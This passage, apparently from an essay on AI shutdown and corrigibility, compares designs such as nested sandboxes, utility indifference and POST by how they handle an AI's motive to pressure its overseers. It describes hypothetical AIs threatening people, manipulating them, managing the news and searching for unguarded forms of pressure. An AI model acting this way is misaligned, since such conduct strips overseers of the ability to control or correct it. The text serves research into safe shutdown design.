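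Neutrality has drawbacks beyond the lost coins in Thorstad's example. An agent that treats its chance of shutdown as fixed may neglect precautions against accidents that would shut it down. It could still threaten people for other reasons, such as to get money for more paperclips.

### Changing the price or removing the motive

| Design | Effect on pressure | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Order of difficulty | Makes work the quicker or surer route | Abilities may develop in the wrong order |
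| Nested sandboxes | Offer an easier exit than manipulation | Nobody can measure how hard people are to influence |
| Slow or sad shutdown | Makes successful pressure worth less | Overseers must recognise the pressure |
| Utility indifference | Removes the direct motive | Managing the news gives the AI a new one |
| Causal indifference | Removes the motive, including managing the news | The AI may still manipulate people for other reasons |
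| POST | Removes the motive to change when shutdown comes | Developers have tested it only on simple agents |

The first three designs only make pressure less worthwhile. The AI still wants people to press the button, and it will look for a form of pressure that the designers forgot to discourage. Soares and colleagues warn against restraining an AI that still wants to misbehave. Their warning applies to all three designs, since a shutdown-seeking AI may search for such a gap every time it considers whether to keep working.

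The other three designs remove the direct motive, at least in theory, but an AI with no desire for shutdown won't switch itself off when it gains a dangerous ability. Overseers can't use shutdown to reward it either, so it needs an ordinary goal, and designers must again choose a safe one. POST would suit the AIs that developers release in the second stage of Goldstein and Robinson's two-stage plan, since they would have no reason to resist shutdown if the training worked.
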